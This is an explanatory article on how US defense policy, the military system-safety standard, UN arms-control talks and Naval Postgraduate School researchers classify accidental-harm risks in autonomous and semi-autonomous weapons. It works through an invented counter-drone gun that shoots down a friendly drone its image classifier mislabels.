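# Taxonomies of AI safety risks in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and of the measures against them

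## What is being classified, and the terms of safety analysis

Many weapons now leave part of an attack to software. A program may pick an object out of a camera or radar picture, label it, follow it and choose when to fire, and in some weapons it also decides whether to fire at all. Militaries call the whole sequence, from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the result, the kill chain. When software gets a step wrong, the weapon can hit people or things its user did not mean to attack. Engineers, defense researchers and diplomats have written several taxonomies of how this happens and what might prevent it. A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting cases into them. These taxonomies deal with safety in the narrow sense of avoiding harm that the weapon's user did not intend. Whether a deliberate attack is lawful or right matters here only where a classification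 uses that question.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Weapons of this kind predate the recent wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect, attack and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous under the US military's current definition.

That sense comes from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (DoD), titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, under the directive, is one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator may be watching, with a switch that stops the weapon, and it still counts as autonomous; DoD calls this variety operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of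 targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may do a good deal besides, such as finding and tracking candidates, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering the missile. The line between the two classes depends on who selects the target. (The US military's system-safety standard uses "semi-autonomous" in another sense, for a degree of control that software has over dangerous hardware.)

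DoD accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group that an operator can select, but not a model of tank. So a drone sent against one formation is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley is autonomous. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether the operator selected those tanks or only the formation they had been in.

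The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must approve each attack. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends partly on how a commander decides to use it, and that decision can change faster than an engineer can change the design. The definitions may also change. The wording above dates from January 2023, and a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

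States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon system, though they have moved closer to one. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The expert group there adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates (UN transcript, 2026). Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify a target, select it and use force against it without a human operator stepping in. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had called the July draft of that paragraph workable. But states accepted the description for the purposes of their talks, and some stressed the limits of what they had accepted. Türkiye's delegate called the paragraph descriptive and without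 prejudice to future understandings, according to a UN transcript. In November a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the conference gave them no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The experts have spent much of their time on single words. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one objection to "lethal" was that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic, and that these weapons also destroy objects and injure people. The chair kept the word but defined it as a capacity to kill, so that a system used only against objects would still be covered. The experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) of that December also clarifies that a weapon is not excluded from the category because a person sets the target's parameters. The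 US directive agrees fairly well with this, since DoD does not count naming a type of target as selecting a target.

### A gun, a drone and an accident

Suppose a military base defends itself against small hostile drones with an automatic gun. A camera sends pictures to an image classifier, a program that labels each flying object as a hostile drone, a friendly drone or a bird. The gun has two modes. In approval mode, it aims at any object labeled hostile but fires only after an operator approves that target. In automatic mode, it fires at objects labeled hostile without waiting for approval, while the operator watches and can stop it.

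Under the directive, the first mode is semi-autonomous and the second is operator-supervised autonomous. Because it has the second mode, the gun as a whole counts as an autonomous weapon system even when that mode is off. DoD normally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons from these approvals if they defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attack and target objects, not people. This gun would probably qualify, but it would still have to go through DoD's testing.

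A survey team from the same army launches a new drone, built to look like a large bird. The classifier's training images included nothing like it. The classifier labels the drone hostile, and the gun, in automatic mode, shoots it down.

Safety analysts break up a story like this with five terms, and people who argue about AI weapons often run them together.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an accident. Here, the hazard is a gun that is allowed to fire based on a classifier's label, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft that the classifier cannot recognize. This hazard was present from the day the survey team unpacked its drone, even if the team never flew it.

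The *failure mode* is the way the system or its use goes wrong, as an observer with no knowledge of the software could describe it. For example, the gun engages a friendly aircraft as hostile.

The *root cause* is the earlier condition or decision to which an analyst traces the failure mode. The gap in the training pictures is the obvious candidate here, but an analyst can look further. Perhaps the survey team bought its drone a year after the classifier's training ended, and perhaps nobody was required to tell the gun's crew about new aircraft. The chain of causes has no natural end. An engineer who can retrain the classifier will tend to stop at the data, while a base commander will tend to stop at the failure to notify the crew, and both can be right about the facts.

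*Harm* is the loss itself, here a drone and a morning's survey. A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. This failure would be less likely if the classifier were retrained on photographs of the new drone, if friendly aircraft carried an identifying radio beacon, or if a rule kept the gun in approval mode while friendly aircraft were flying. Keeping people away from the ground beneath the line of fire would not save the drone, but it would limit the harm from falling wreckage.

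Published sources define these terms differently. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats accidents as failures that end in unintended harm to humans. Under that definition, shooting down the survey drone is a failure but not an accident if the wreck lands in an empty field. The looser everyday sense of "accident", which includes lost equipment, suits the example better. DoD's central term is *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, which plainly covers the drone.

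A gun that does not respond to a real attack has also failed. This limits mitigation, because the surest way to avoid unintended engagements is never to fire. DoD explicitly rules out that reading, saying that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

### Trained models, distribution shift and automation bias

An older gun might have worked by written rules, such as one that treats anything below a certain speed and size as a bird and ignores it. Such rules can be crude or wrong, but an engineer can read them, notice that a small, slow drone would be ignored too, and add a rule to correct this.

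Developers train the classifier instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect thousands of correctly labelled pictures and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its labels mostly match the given ones. They then test it on pictures they held back. What the model has learned is spread across many numbers, and no single line corresponds to "bird-shaped aircraft". A simple classifier of this sort also has no way to report that an object is unlike anything in its training pictures. It computes a score for each of its three labels and outputs the one with the highest score, so it still labels such an object a hostile drone, a friendly drone or a bird.

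Engineers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use *distribution shift*. A little arithmetic shows why ordinary test results give no warning of it. The overall error rate is a weighted average: for each type of object, take the share of pictures that show it, multiply by the error rate on that type, and add up the products. In symbols,

error = Σ p(t) × e(t),

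where p(t) is the share of type t and e(t) the error rate on it. In the developers' test the bird-shaped drone has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however badly the classifier handles it. Say that the test shows an error rate of 1 percent. Now the base starts to fly the new drone, which makes up 2 percent of what the camera sees, and the classifier gets it wrong every time. The error rate in use becomes 0.98 × 1 percent + 2 percent, or just under 3 percent. That may still look tolerable on a report. For the survey team it means that the gun will fire at every flight. (The figures are invented, like the gun.)

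Approval mode might have saved the drone, but the operator could still have approved the shot because of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The operator sees a small dark shape and the word "hostile", has a few seconds to decide, and has watched the classifier get it right for months. Even if a person approved it, the engagement would still count as unintended, because nobody meant to attack their own side's aircraft.

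UNIDIR includes automation bias in a chart of possible causes of failure and argues more generally that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. It bases this partly on aerospace research, which found that more automation has sometimes made the human's job harder by increasing the workload and reducing awareness of the situation, so that the person struggles to work out what the system is doing in time to step in. This evidence comes from aircraft, not guns, and it shows that human approval is a weaker check than it appears, though not a worthless one.

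### One accident, sorted five ways

Even if everyone accepted the version in which the gun was in automatic mode, and agreed on every fact of it, there would still be at least five reasonable ways to classify the accident, each grouping it with different cases.

| Sorted by | Where the accident goes | What else goes there |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gap in the training data | A scout drone that overlooks a new type of truck |
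| Stage of the life cycle | Data collection, or use, if the drone was bought later | Training pictures filed under the wrong label, or, under use, a crew that never cleans the camera lens |
| Component | Image classifier | A decoy that the classifier takes for a real drone |
| Harm | Loss of friendly equipment | A friendly drone shot down by a soldier with a rifle |
| Remedy | Reliable marking of friendly aircraft | A helicopter fired on because its beacon was off |

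A classification by harm would include the rifleman in the fourth row, but a classification by component could not, because he uses no AI. The second row shows that an accident's category can also depend on a detail of its history that an investigator may not know. DoD requires the branch that owns a weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. If the survey drone arrived after the gun, an investigator could reasonably classify the accident as a lapse in that monitoring rather than a problem with the original data collection.

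The classification also depends on the gun's mode. If an operator approved the shot, a taxonomy confined to autonomous weapons might omit the case, while one that also covers semi-autonomous weapons might move it from "classifier" to "operator", even though the drone, the picture and the wrong label are the same. UNIDIR avoids some of this problem because its chart spreads the causes over the weapon's whole setting, including the user, the interface, the environment, friendly forces and adversaries. However, one event can then appear in several places, which hardly matters in a list of examples but would distort a count.

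So the right arrangement depends on what it is for. One use is to find hazards before anything has gone wrong. For example, an engineer working down the list reaches "objects missing from the training data" and asks the base which aircraft it flies. Here the list should be as complete as possible, and overlapping entries do no harm.

A taxonomy can also be used to assign remedies, in which case its categories should match the people who can act, such as those who collect the data, write the operators' procedures or control the airspace. "Classifier error" is a poor category for this purpose even when it is accurate, because several different people could have prevented the error and the label does not identify any of them.

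Comparing accidents requires stricter classification. To learn whether guns like this one fail more often through bad data or through hasty approval, analysts need categories that do not overlap, and two analysts working separately must put the same case in the same category. They also need a rule for where to stop tracing root causes, because otherwise an engineer and a commander could each choose the stopping point that suits them.

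Negotiators need shared terms. Governments that will never show each other their training data could still agree that "fired on a friendly or civilian aircraft" is a type of event, and might even agree to report such events. For negotiators, classifying risks by failure mode or by harm therefore has an advantage over any scheme that depends on knowing what is inside the weapon.

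## How US weapons policy and the military safety standard classify failures

If the counter-drone gun were American, its engineers would have to work with two official classifications of failures. DoD Directive 3000.09 lists causes of failure and sets rules for testing and review. For detailed safety work, it refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, which grades hazards by severity and sets how thoroughly engineers must check each piece of software.

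### The directive's causes of failure

The directive aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, in semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. DoD defines a failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. A crew that wrongly believes its gun has stopped tracking has therefore met a failure too, and may do real damage while trying to fix a healthy gun. The definition goes on to possible causes:

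- human error
- faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions
- degraded communications
- software coding errors
- enemy cyberattack, or infiltration of the industrial supply chain
- jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

The words "including, but not limited to" precede the list, so it is not exhaustive. Its entries also overlap. Suppose an enemy copies the signal of a friendly beacon, a coding error makes the gun's receiver accept the copy, and the operator overlooks a second display that clearly shows the object coming from enemy territory. If the gun then doesn't fire, an investigator could attribute that one failure to spoofing, a coding error and human error.

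Enemies cause some of the listed failures, and engineers need to treat these differently from failures caused by worn-out parts. Engineers can measure how often a part fails, but an enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it again. A decoy that fooled the gun once in a thousand trials may therefore fool it every time in a war.

The survey drone case does not fit the list well. The classifier ran as its developers wrote it, so there was no coding error, and nothing in the gun broke. Failing to tell the crew about the new aircraft might count as human error. The closest entry is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", but that describes what the developers expected and does not point to any part of the gun or its history. An engineer working down the list would have to ask what the team has failed to anticipate, which is almost impossible to answer. Someone at the base could find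 out in an afternoon which aircraft are missing from the training pictures, but nothing on the list would prompt the engineer to ask.

Human Rights Watch (2023) took the list as DoD's recognition that autonomous weapons have numerous weaknesses and risks. That reading is fair, but almost every entry would apply equally to a crewed aircraft or an ordinary missile, so the list alone is no evidence of how much risk autonomy adds.

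### Testing and review, from 2012 to 2026

DoD first issued the directive in November 2012, amended it in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2017 amendment kept the 2012 aim word for word. The causes of failure in the 2023 text are the same as in 2012, apart from small changes in wording, but the rules around them changed more.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets | Force used against such people or objects |
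| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operational constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Software changed after testing | Regression test | "Best-available" DoD methods |
| AI | No separate rules | Tests of robustness, and of how quickly developers can reprogram the software on new data |
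| Safety standard | None named | MIL-STD-882E |

The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement includes near misses. If the gun fires at the survey drone and misses, that counts as an unintended engagement, whereas the 2012 definition excluded it because the shot caused no damage. The change is useful for learning from failures, because misses are likely to outnumber hits and the reason for the shot is the same whether it hits or misses.

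The effect of dropping the communications rule is harder to judge. In 2012, DoD required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone that lost its radio link would not choose a new target on its own. The 2023 text omits this requirement, though it still lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. Two other provisions partly replace it. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already rules out such a choice, and any weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its operator intended must break off or ask for further input. A drone without a radio link cannot ask, so it should break off. A careful designer would infer the old rule from these provisions, but a designer in a hurry might not think to test for a lost link.

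A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Engineers have a special reason to run such tests on trained models, because retraining adjusts numbers throughout the model. If the developers retrain the gun's classifier on pictures of the survey drone, the new version could miss an enemy drone that the old one caught. DoD still requires engineers to confirm that a change has not degraded critical safety features, but gives them more freedom in how they do it.

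Before any of this, engineers must carry out what DoD calls verification and validation on both hardware and software, and the weapon must then undergo realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. The tests must include a search for unplanned behavior. For weapons that need senior approval, the three officials must also confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that a working arrangement exists for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The gun would probably be exempt from that review, but not from the testing or later monitoring.

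Programs may not always do this monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten officials who were building ten AI projects for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Such monitoring would have caught the survey drone. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The auditors measured them against the Pentagon's general AI guidelines, which are a memo, and not against the directive.

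The 2023 revision of the directive did not alarm people who build robotic weapons. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new text, which grew from 15 pages to 24, made the process easier to follow without imposing major new limits. It added a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review and a working group to advise officials. Outsiders have little way to check how well the process works because, as DefenseScoop (2026) noted, DoD has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

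The directive is also due for an update. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered one within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed cycle of revision for the first time. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the deadline passed on September 3. In a June letter to the Secretary of Defense, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would mitigate the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. A 2023 law gives Congress a partial check by requiring the secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Congress has also considered going further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill on autonomous weapons and a less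 detailed House version that would leave more to the Pentagon, and says it is uncertain whether the legislation will finally pass.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades a hazard

DoD issued revision E of the standard, titled *System Safety*, in May 2012. Revision E was still current in September 2023, when DoD published Change 1 to it. The January 2023 directive refers to revision E. The standard's tables do not distinguish trained models from other software.

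The standard calls an accident a *mishap* and defines it as an unintended event that kills, injures or sickens people, damages or destroys equipment or property, or harms the environment. The loss of the survey drone is a mishap, even though UNIDIR would not call it an accident. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, choose measures to reduce it, verify that the measures work and find someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk. They then track each hazard for as long as the weapon is in service.

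To assess a risk, they begin with the severity of the mishap that the hazard could cause. *Catastrophic* covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. *Critical* covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in the hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A *marginal* mishap costs someone at least one day of work, or costs at least $100,000. Anything less is *negligible*. (Each level also has an equivalent for environmental damage.)

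For hardware, engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is, on a scale that runs from frequent through probable, occasional, remote and improbable to eliminated. A risk matrix combines likelihood and severity into a rating of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if it is occasional and a serious risk if it is remote. Under DoD's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept medium and low risks, but more senior officials must accept serious and high ones. The directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The acceptance rules are probably the best available guide to what "acceptable" means, because in practice a risk becomes acceptable when an official with the required authority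 accepts it.

Software does not fit this scheme, and DoD admits as much in the standard: engineers can hardly estimate the probability that a single software function will fail, and past data will not supply it. A calculation with invented figures shows the difficulty. Say that crewed helicopters will pass the gun 2,000 times during its service life, and that the gun would wrongly fire on one pass in a million. The chance of at least one such shot is about

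2,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002.

In the example figures in DoD's appendix, a probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred counts as occasional, so this is a high risk. To lower the probability to remote, the engineers would need an error rate below one in two million passes. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about six million test passes without a wrong shot, because n such passes show only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The test passes would also have to resemble future ones in weather, light and aircraft types, an assumption that failed in the case of the survey drone.

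For software, DoD assesses how much control the software has rather than the likelihood of a mishap. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories, then combine that category with the severity of the potential mishap to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5. Functions rated 1 need the most checking.

| Control category | What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
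|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
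| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no action by the operator is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that bears on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets what DoD calls the level of rigor. At index 1, engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no further safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no bearing on safety. If a team doesn't complete the work for index 1, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. If the work for index 2, 3 or 4 is incomplete,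 the recorded risk is by default serious, medium or low, respectively.

The index is practical because engineers can compute it on the first day of a project, before there is anything to test. But it measures how much effort is required of a program, so a team that has done all of the work still has no figure for how often the software will fail.

### The index of the counter-drone gun

How severe it is for the gun to fire on a friendly aircraft depends heavily on the aircraft. If the survey drone cost $40,000, its loss is negligible and the index is 4, whatever the gun's mode. But if crewed helicopters use the same airspace, the classifier could give one the label that starts the gun, since none of its three labels fits a helicopter. Firing on a crewed helicopter is a catastrophic mishap.

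Suppose the gun, in automatic mode, fires one second after the classifier labels an object. The operator has a stop switch, but nobody can reliably notice a wrong label, judge it and press the switch within a second, so the software falls in category 1. If the engineers add a separately wired receiver that blocks the trigger whenever it detects a friendly beacon, an independent mechanism has time to intervene, and the software moves to category 2.

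A cautious assessor would keep approval mode in category 2 if the operator sees only the camera's picture with the word "hostile" beside it. Approval mode meets one requirement of category 3, because the operator must complete the command to fire. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard, and an operator who sees only that display is hardly independent of the classifier. The assessor would grant category 3 only if the operator also had other information, such as radar and beacon data, that does not pass through the classifier.

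| Mode | Safeguard | Control category | Index for the survey drone | Index for a helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Stop switch, with one second to use it | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Automatic | Independent beacon lock on the trigger | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Approval | Operator sees the camera picture and the label | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Approval | Operator also has independent radar and beacon data, with the beacon lock in place | 3 | 4 | 2 |

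Requiring a person to approve each shot therefore does little to reduce the safety work required of the engineers. At best, the software moves from index 1 to index 2, which removes the requirement to analyze the code. Even that reduction is lost while the gun keeps its automatic mode, because both modes use the same classifier, which has to meet the stricter requirement. Analyzing the code is worthwhile for the program that switches between modes, since a mistake there could leave the gun in automatic mode after the crew had selected approval. But an engineer would learn almost nothing from the classifier's code about how it will classify a bird-shaped drone.

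The table also shows that "semi-autonomous" has two meanings, so an official who hears a weapon described that way needs to know which document the speaker has in mind. Under the directive, the gun with its beacon lock is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode because it selects its own targets. Under the standard, the same software in the same mode is semi-autonomous because an independent mechanism has time to stop it. The reverse can also happen. If an operator picks out a tank and launches a missile that steers itself to the target and cannot be called back, the missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the tank, but its steering software would probably be classed as autonomous under the standard.

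On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, including guns of this kind, and he issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Approvers must treat delay itself as a risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that they will issue interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

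There is a good case for the rule, because a base without a working gun is also in danger and a second review of an identical gun may find nothing new. The rule's effect on the survey drone depends on how officials read "material change". When the survey team unpacked its drone, the friendly traffic around the gun changed, but the gun, its settings and its task stayed the same. An official who looks only for changes in the gun will rely on the old review. The directive's monitoring duty, which extends to changes in the operational environment, supports requiring a new one.

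### Which remedy comes first

Once engineers have graded a hazard, DoD wants them to try remedies in a fixed order of preference. They should first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. If they cannot, they should alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe. Next come engineered devices that interrupt the course of events, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, DoD advises against relying on that last group alone. (The four safety strategies in the Naval Postgraduate School's taxonomy overlap with this order.)

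For the gun, the first choice might be mechanical stops on the mount that keep the barrel from pointing into the corridor friendly aircraft use. These would eliminate the hazard there as long as the aircraft stay in the corridor. The second might be ammunition that destroys itself in flight, which would reduce the harm to people on the ground. The third is the beacon lock, an engineered device. The fourth could be a buzzer that warns the operator when an object took off from the base's own airstrip. The last is a standing order to use approval mode whenever friendly aircraft are flying.

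The order of precedence makes sense for most machines, because a mechanical stop works whether or not the crew remembers a standing order. But the upper part of the ranking is less sound for a trained model. Retraining the classifier on pictures of the survey drone changes the design, so it ranks above the beacon lock, which is an added device. Yet retraining improves the classifier only on aircraft that somebody has thought to photograph, whereas the lock protects any aircraft with a working beacon, including one that joins the fleet next year. Designing the danger out is the best remedy when engineers know what their design will do, but they do not know this for a classifier.

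This order of preference also conflicts somewhat with the control categories. Requiring a person to approve each shot can help move software into a milder category, but a safeguard that depends on a person's alertness and training resembles the measures that DoD ranks last. An engineer who follows the order would give the operator independent information before counting the operator's presence as a safeguard.

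### What the standard can do for AI

Kroll and Berzins, computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) for the Navy's aviation warfare center. They examined how far this kind of analysis applies to AI, and their central argument is about specifications.

A specification states what a program should do, either by listing the correct output for each input or by giving the rules the program must use to compute it. Engineers *verify* the program by comparing its behavior with the specification, and *validate* it by asking whether the specification captures what the users wanted. With the older gun's written rule for birds, an engineer could verify that the program ignored small, slow objects, and then point out during validation that some of them are hostile drones.

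The classifier has no such rule. The closest thing it has to a specification is its training pictures and training objective. Kroll and Berzins say that such a specification is defined inductively, from examples, and they ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

It is easy to write a requirement that the classifier label no more than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as hostile. Such requirements are useful, but this one is incomplete until it specifies which friendly aircraft, at what distance and in what weather. The only practical way to specify these conditions is with a set of test pictures, which makes the requirement a collection of examples again, with the same gaps.

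Some of the tasks at index 1 therefore work better than others for a trained classifier. Engineers can analyze the architecture as usual, by tracing what the classifier's label can set in motion and what can block it. They can analyze the design if they count the choice of pictures and labels as part of it. The missing specification hinders the analysis of requirements, and analyzing the code reveals little. Safety tests still find faults, but they can't cover all possible pictures. The index depends on the software's authority and the severity of the mishap, so a hand-written program and a trained one in the same place get the same number. That number is still a reasonable guide to how much evidence a program needs, but it doesn't help engineers decide what would count as evidence.

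Kroll and Berzins classify AI systems by three distinctions, though they concede that the scheme is incomplete and fits some systems poorly. One distinction is between *data-driven* and *model-driven* designs. In a data-driven system, the developers' main decisions are about what data to collect, which sensor to use, how to label the data, and how soon it goes out of date. In a model-driven system, their main decisions are about structure. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a program that diagnoses engine faults by following fault trees and maintenance manuals written by experts.

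Engineers can verify a model-driven system more easily because somebody wrote its parts down. But a written rule looks like a fact and can hide the assumptions behind it. The older gun's speed limit for birds rests on an assumption about birds and drones that becomes less accurate as drones change. A data-driven system is harder to verify, but its link to the world is easier to question because an investigator can ask for the pictures and look for what is missing. It can also be easier to repair, since developers of a model-driven system must alter the system itself when its rules don't match reality.

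Both kinds become less suited to the world as it changes, and some systems cause part of that change. Kroll and Berzins describe a program that recommends engine maintenance. Technicians follow its advice, their work is recorded, and developers use those records to build the next version. If the program recommends servicing an engine too often, the records will show frequent servicing followed by healthy engines, and they will never include evidence that less servicing would have been enough.

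The difference between *direct automation* and *decision support* resembles the one between the gun's two modes. Kroll and Berzins reject as a gross oversimplification the common assumption that people have tighter control over a system merely because a person stands between its output and the effect. Every system involves people somewhere. An e-mail server delivers messages without asking anyone, yet its administrators can see how much harmful mail it blocks, change its settings and remove a bad message from users' inboxes afterward. Kroll and Berzins would have an engineer ask whether the people can notice that something has gone wrong, override a single decision, and stop the effect before it happens. By those criteria, the gun's approval mode could be worse than the e-mail server if the operator has a few seconds and one small picture. Kroll and Berzins also cite studies in which people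 rated a machine's advice as poorer than a human's, regardless of its actual quality, yet followed it more often. An operator who claims to distrust the classifier may therefore still not overrule it.

The standard's control categories come fairly close to this view, since they depend on time and independence, not just on whether an operator is present. However, the matrix does not distinguish between *closed-world* and *open-world* systems. A door that admits known employees works in a closed world because it has to recognize a finite list of people, while the gun works in an open world because anything may fly past. The gun's classifier will get a new kind of object wrong unless its developers have built in a "none of the above" answer and a method that supports it. Even then, the pair point out, it is hard to put a limit on how often the classifier will fail to use that answer. If the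 standard's procedure also asked assessors whether the software works in an open or a closed world, they would have a reason to treat the gun's classifier more strictly than the door's, even where both had the same index.

Kroll and Berzins overstate one point when they write that performance in real use is necessarily lower than in the laboratory, because data sets are finite. It is usually lower, but the error rate also depends on the mix of objects. A gun tested mostly on difficult pictures could do better at a base where nearly everything in the sky is a seagull. Their argument requires only the weaker claim that a laboratory result sets no limit on how bad performance in use can get.

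Kroll and Berzins define assurance of such a system's safety as a skeptical expert's belief that a stated property will hold under stated operating conditions. The expert may be a tester, a certification body or a higher command, and must be able to see as much of the system's detail as the assurance argument requires. The gun's crew will never read that argument, so their confidence rests on the competence of the safety panel that did. The military standard has always worked this way for the people who use the equipment. With a trained model, the panel itself has weaker grounds for confidence. Kroll and Berzins find no complete assurance argument at present for either data-driven or model-driven systems, and they describe current practice as ad hoc.

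Of the techniques Kroll and Berzins mention, the most useful for weapons is to put bounds around what the software has learned. If engineers can show that every action within certain limits is safe, they no longer need to predict which action the model will select. For the gun, the limits might be a sector of sky, a minimum altitude and a block on firing at anything with a beacon, all enforced by ordinary code that an engineer can specify, read and verify at index 1. The classifier could then mislabel every object without causing the gun to fire outside those limits. Kroll and Berzins warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may shift. The sector is safe only while friendly pilots stay out of it, and the block protects only aircraft whose beacons are on. However, a base commander can check these conditions, while nobody can check the numbers inside the model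 in the same way.

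## The Naval Postgraduate School taxonomy of failure modes, root causes and mitigations

The military standard specifies how strictly to check the gun's classifier, but it doesn't list the ways a trained model can fail. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the Air Force office that drafted a revision in January 2021 called the standard's guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), was compiling a list of these failures in a Navy study that ran from October 2020 to October 2021. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a taxonomy of safety risks, possible root causes and mitigation strategies.

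The study concerns tactical decision aids, which are decision-support programs that help a crew decide what to engage and how. The taxonomy also covers aids that run in an automated mode, so it suits both modes of the counter-drone gun. The study drew on published research, workshops, talks with experts and invented combat scenarios, and does not mention accident records among its sources. The taxonomy therefore lists what specialists expect to go wrong, but not how often it does.

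### Three reasons for concern

Johnson and colleagues begin by describing learning systems as non-deterministic, complex and adaptive. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) uses "non-deterministic" loosely, to mean that results vary when a system applies learned patterns to new data. If nobody retrains the gun's classifier, it will normally give the same picture the same label every time. Running one test a thousand times makes sense if a program's output is random, but to test a fixed classifier, the tester needs a thousand different pictures.

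The next reason is dependence on data. Developers need data to train, evaluate and validate a model, and the model needs more data to operate. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains that this data is harder for armed forces to get than for advertisers, because military data may be classified, may not have been saved, or may not exist until a fleet holds an exercise to produce it.

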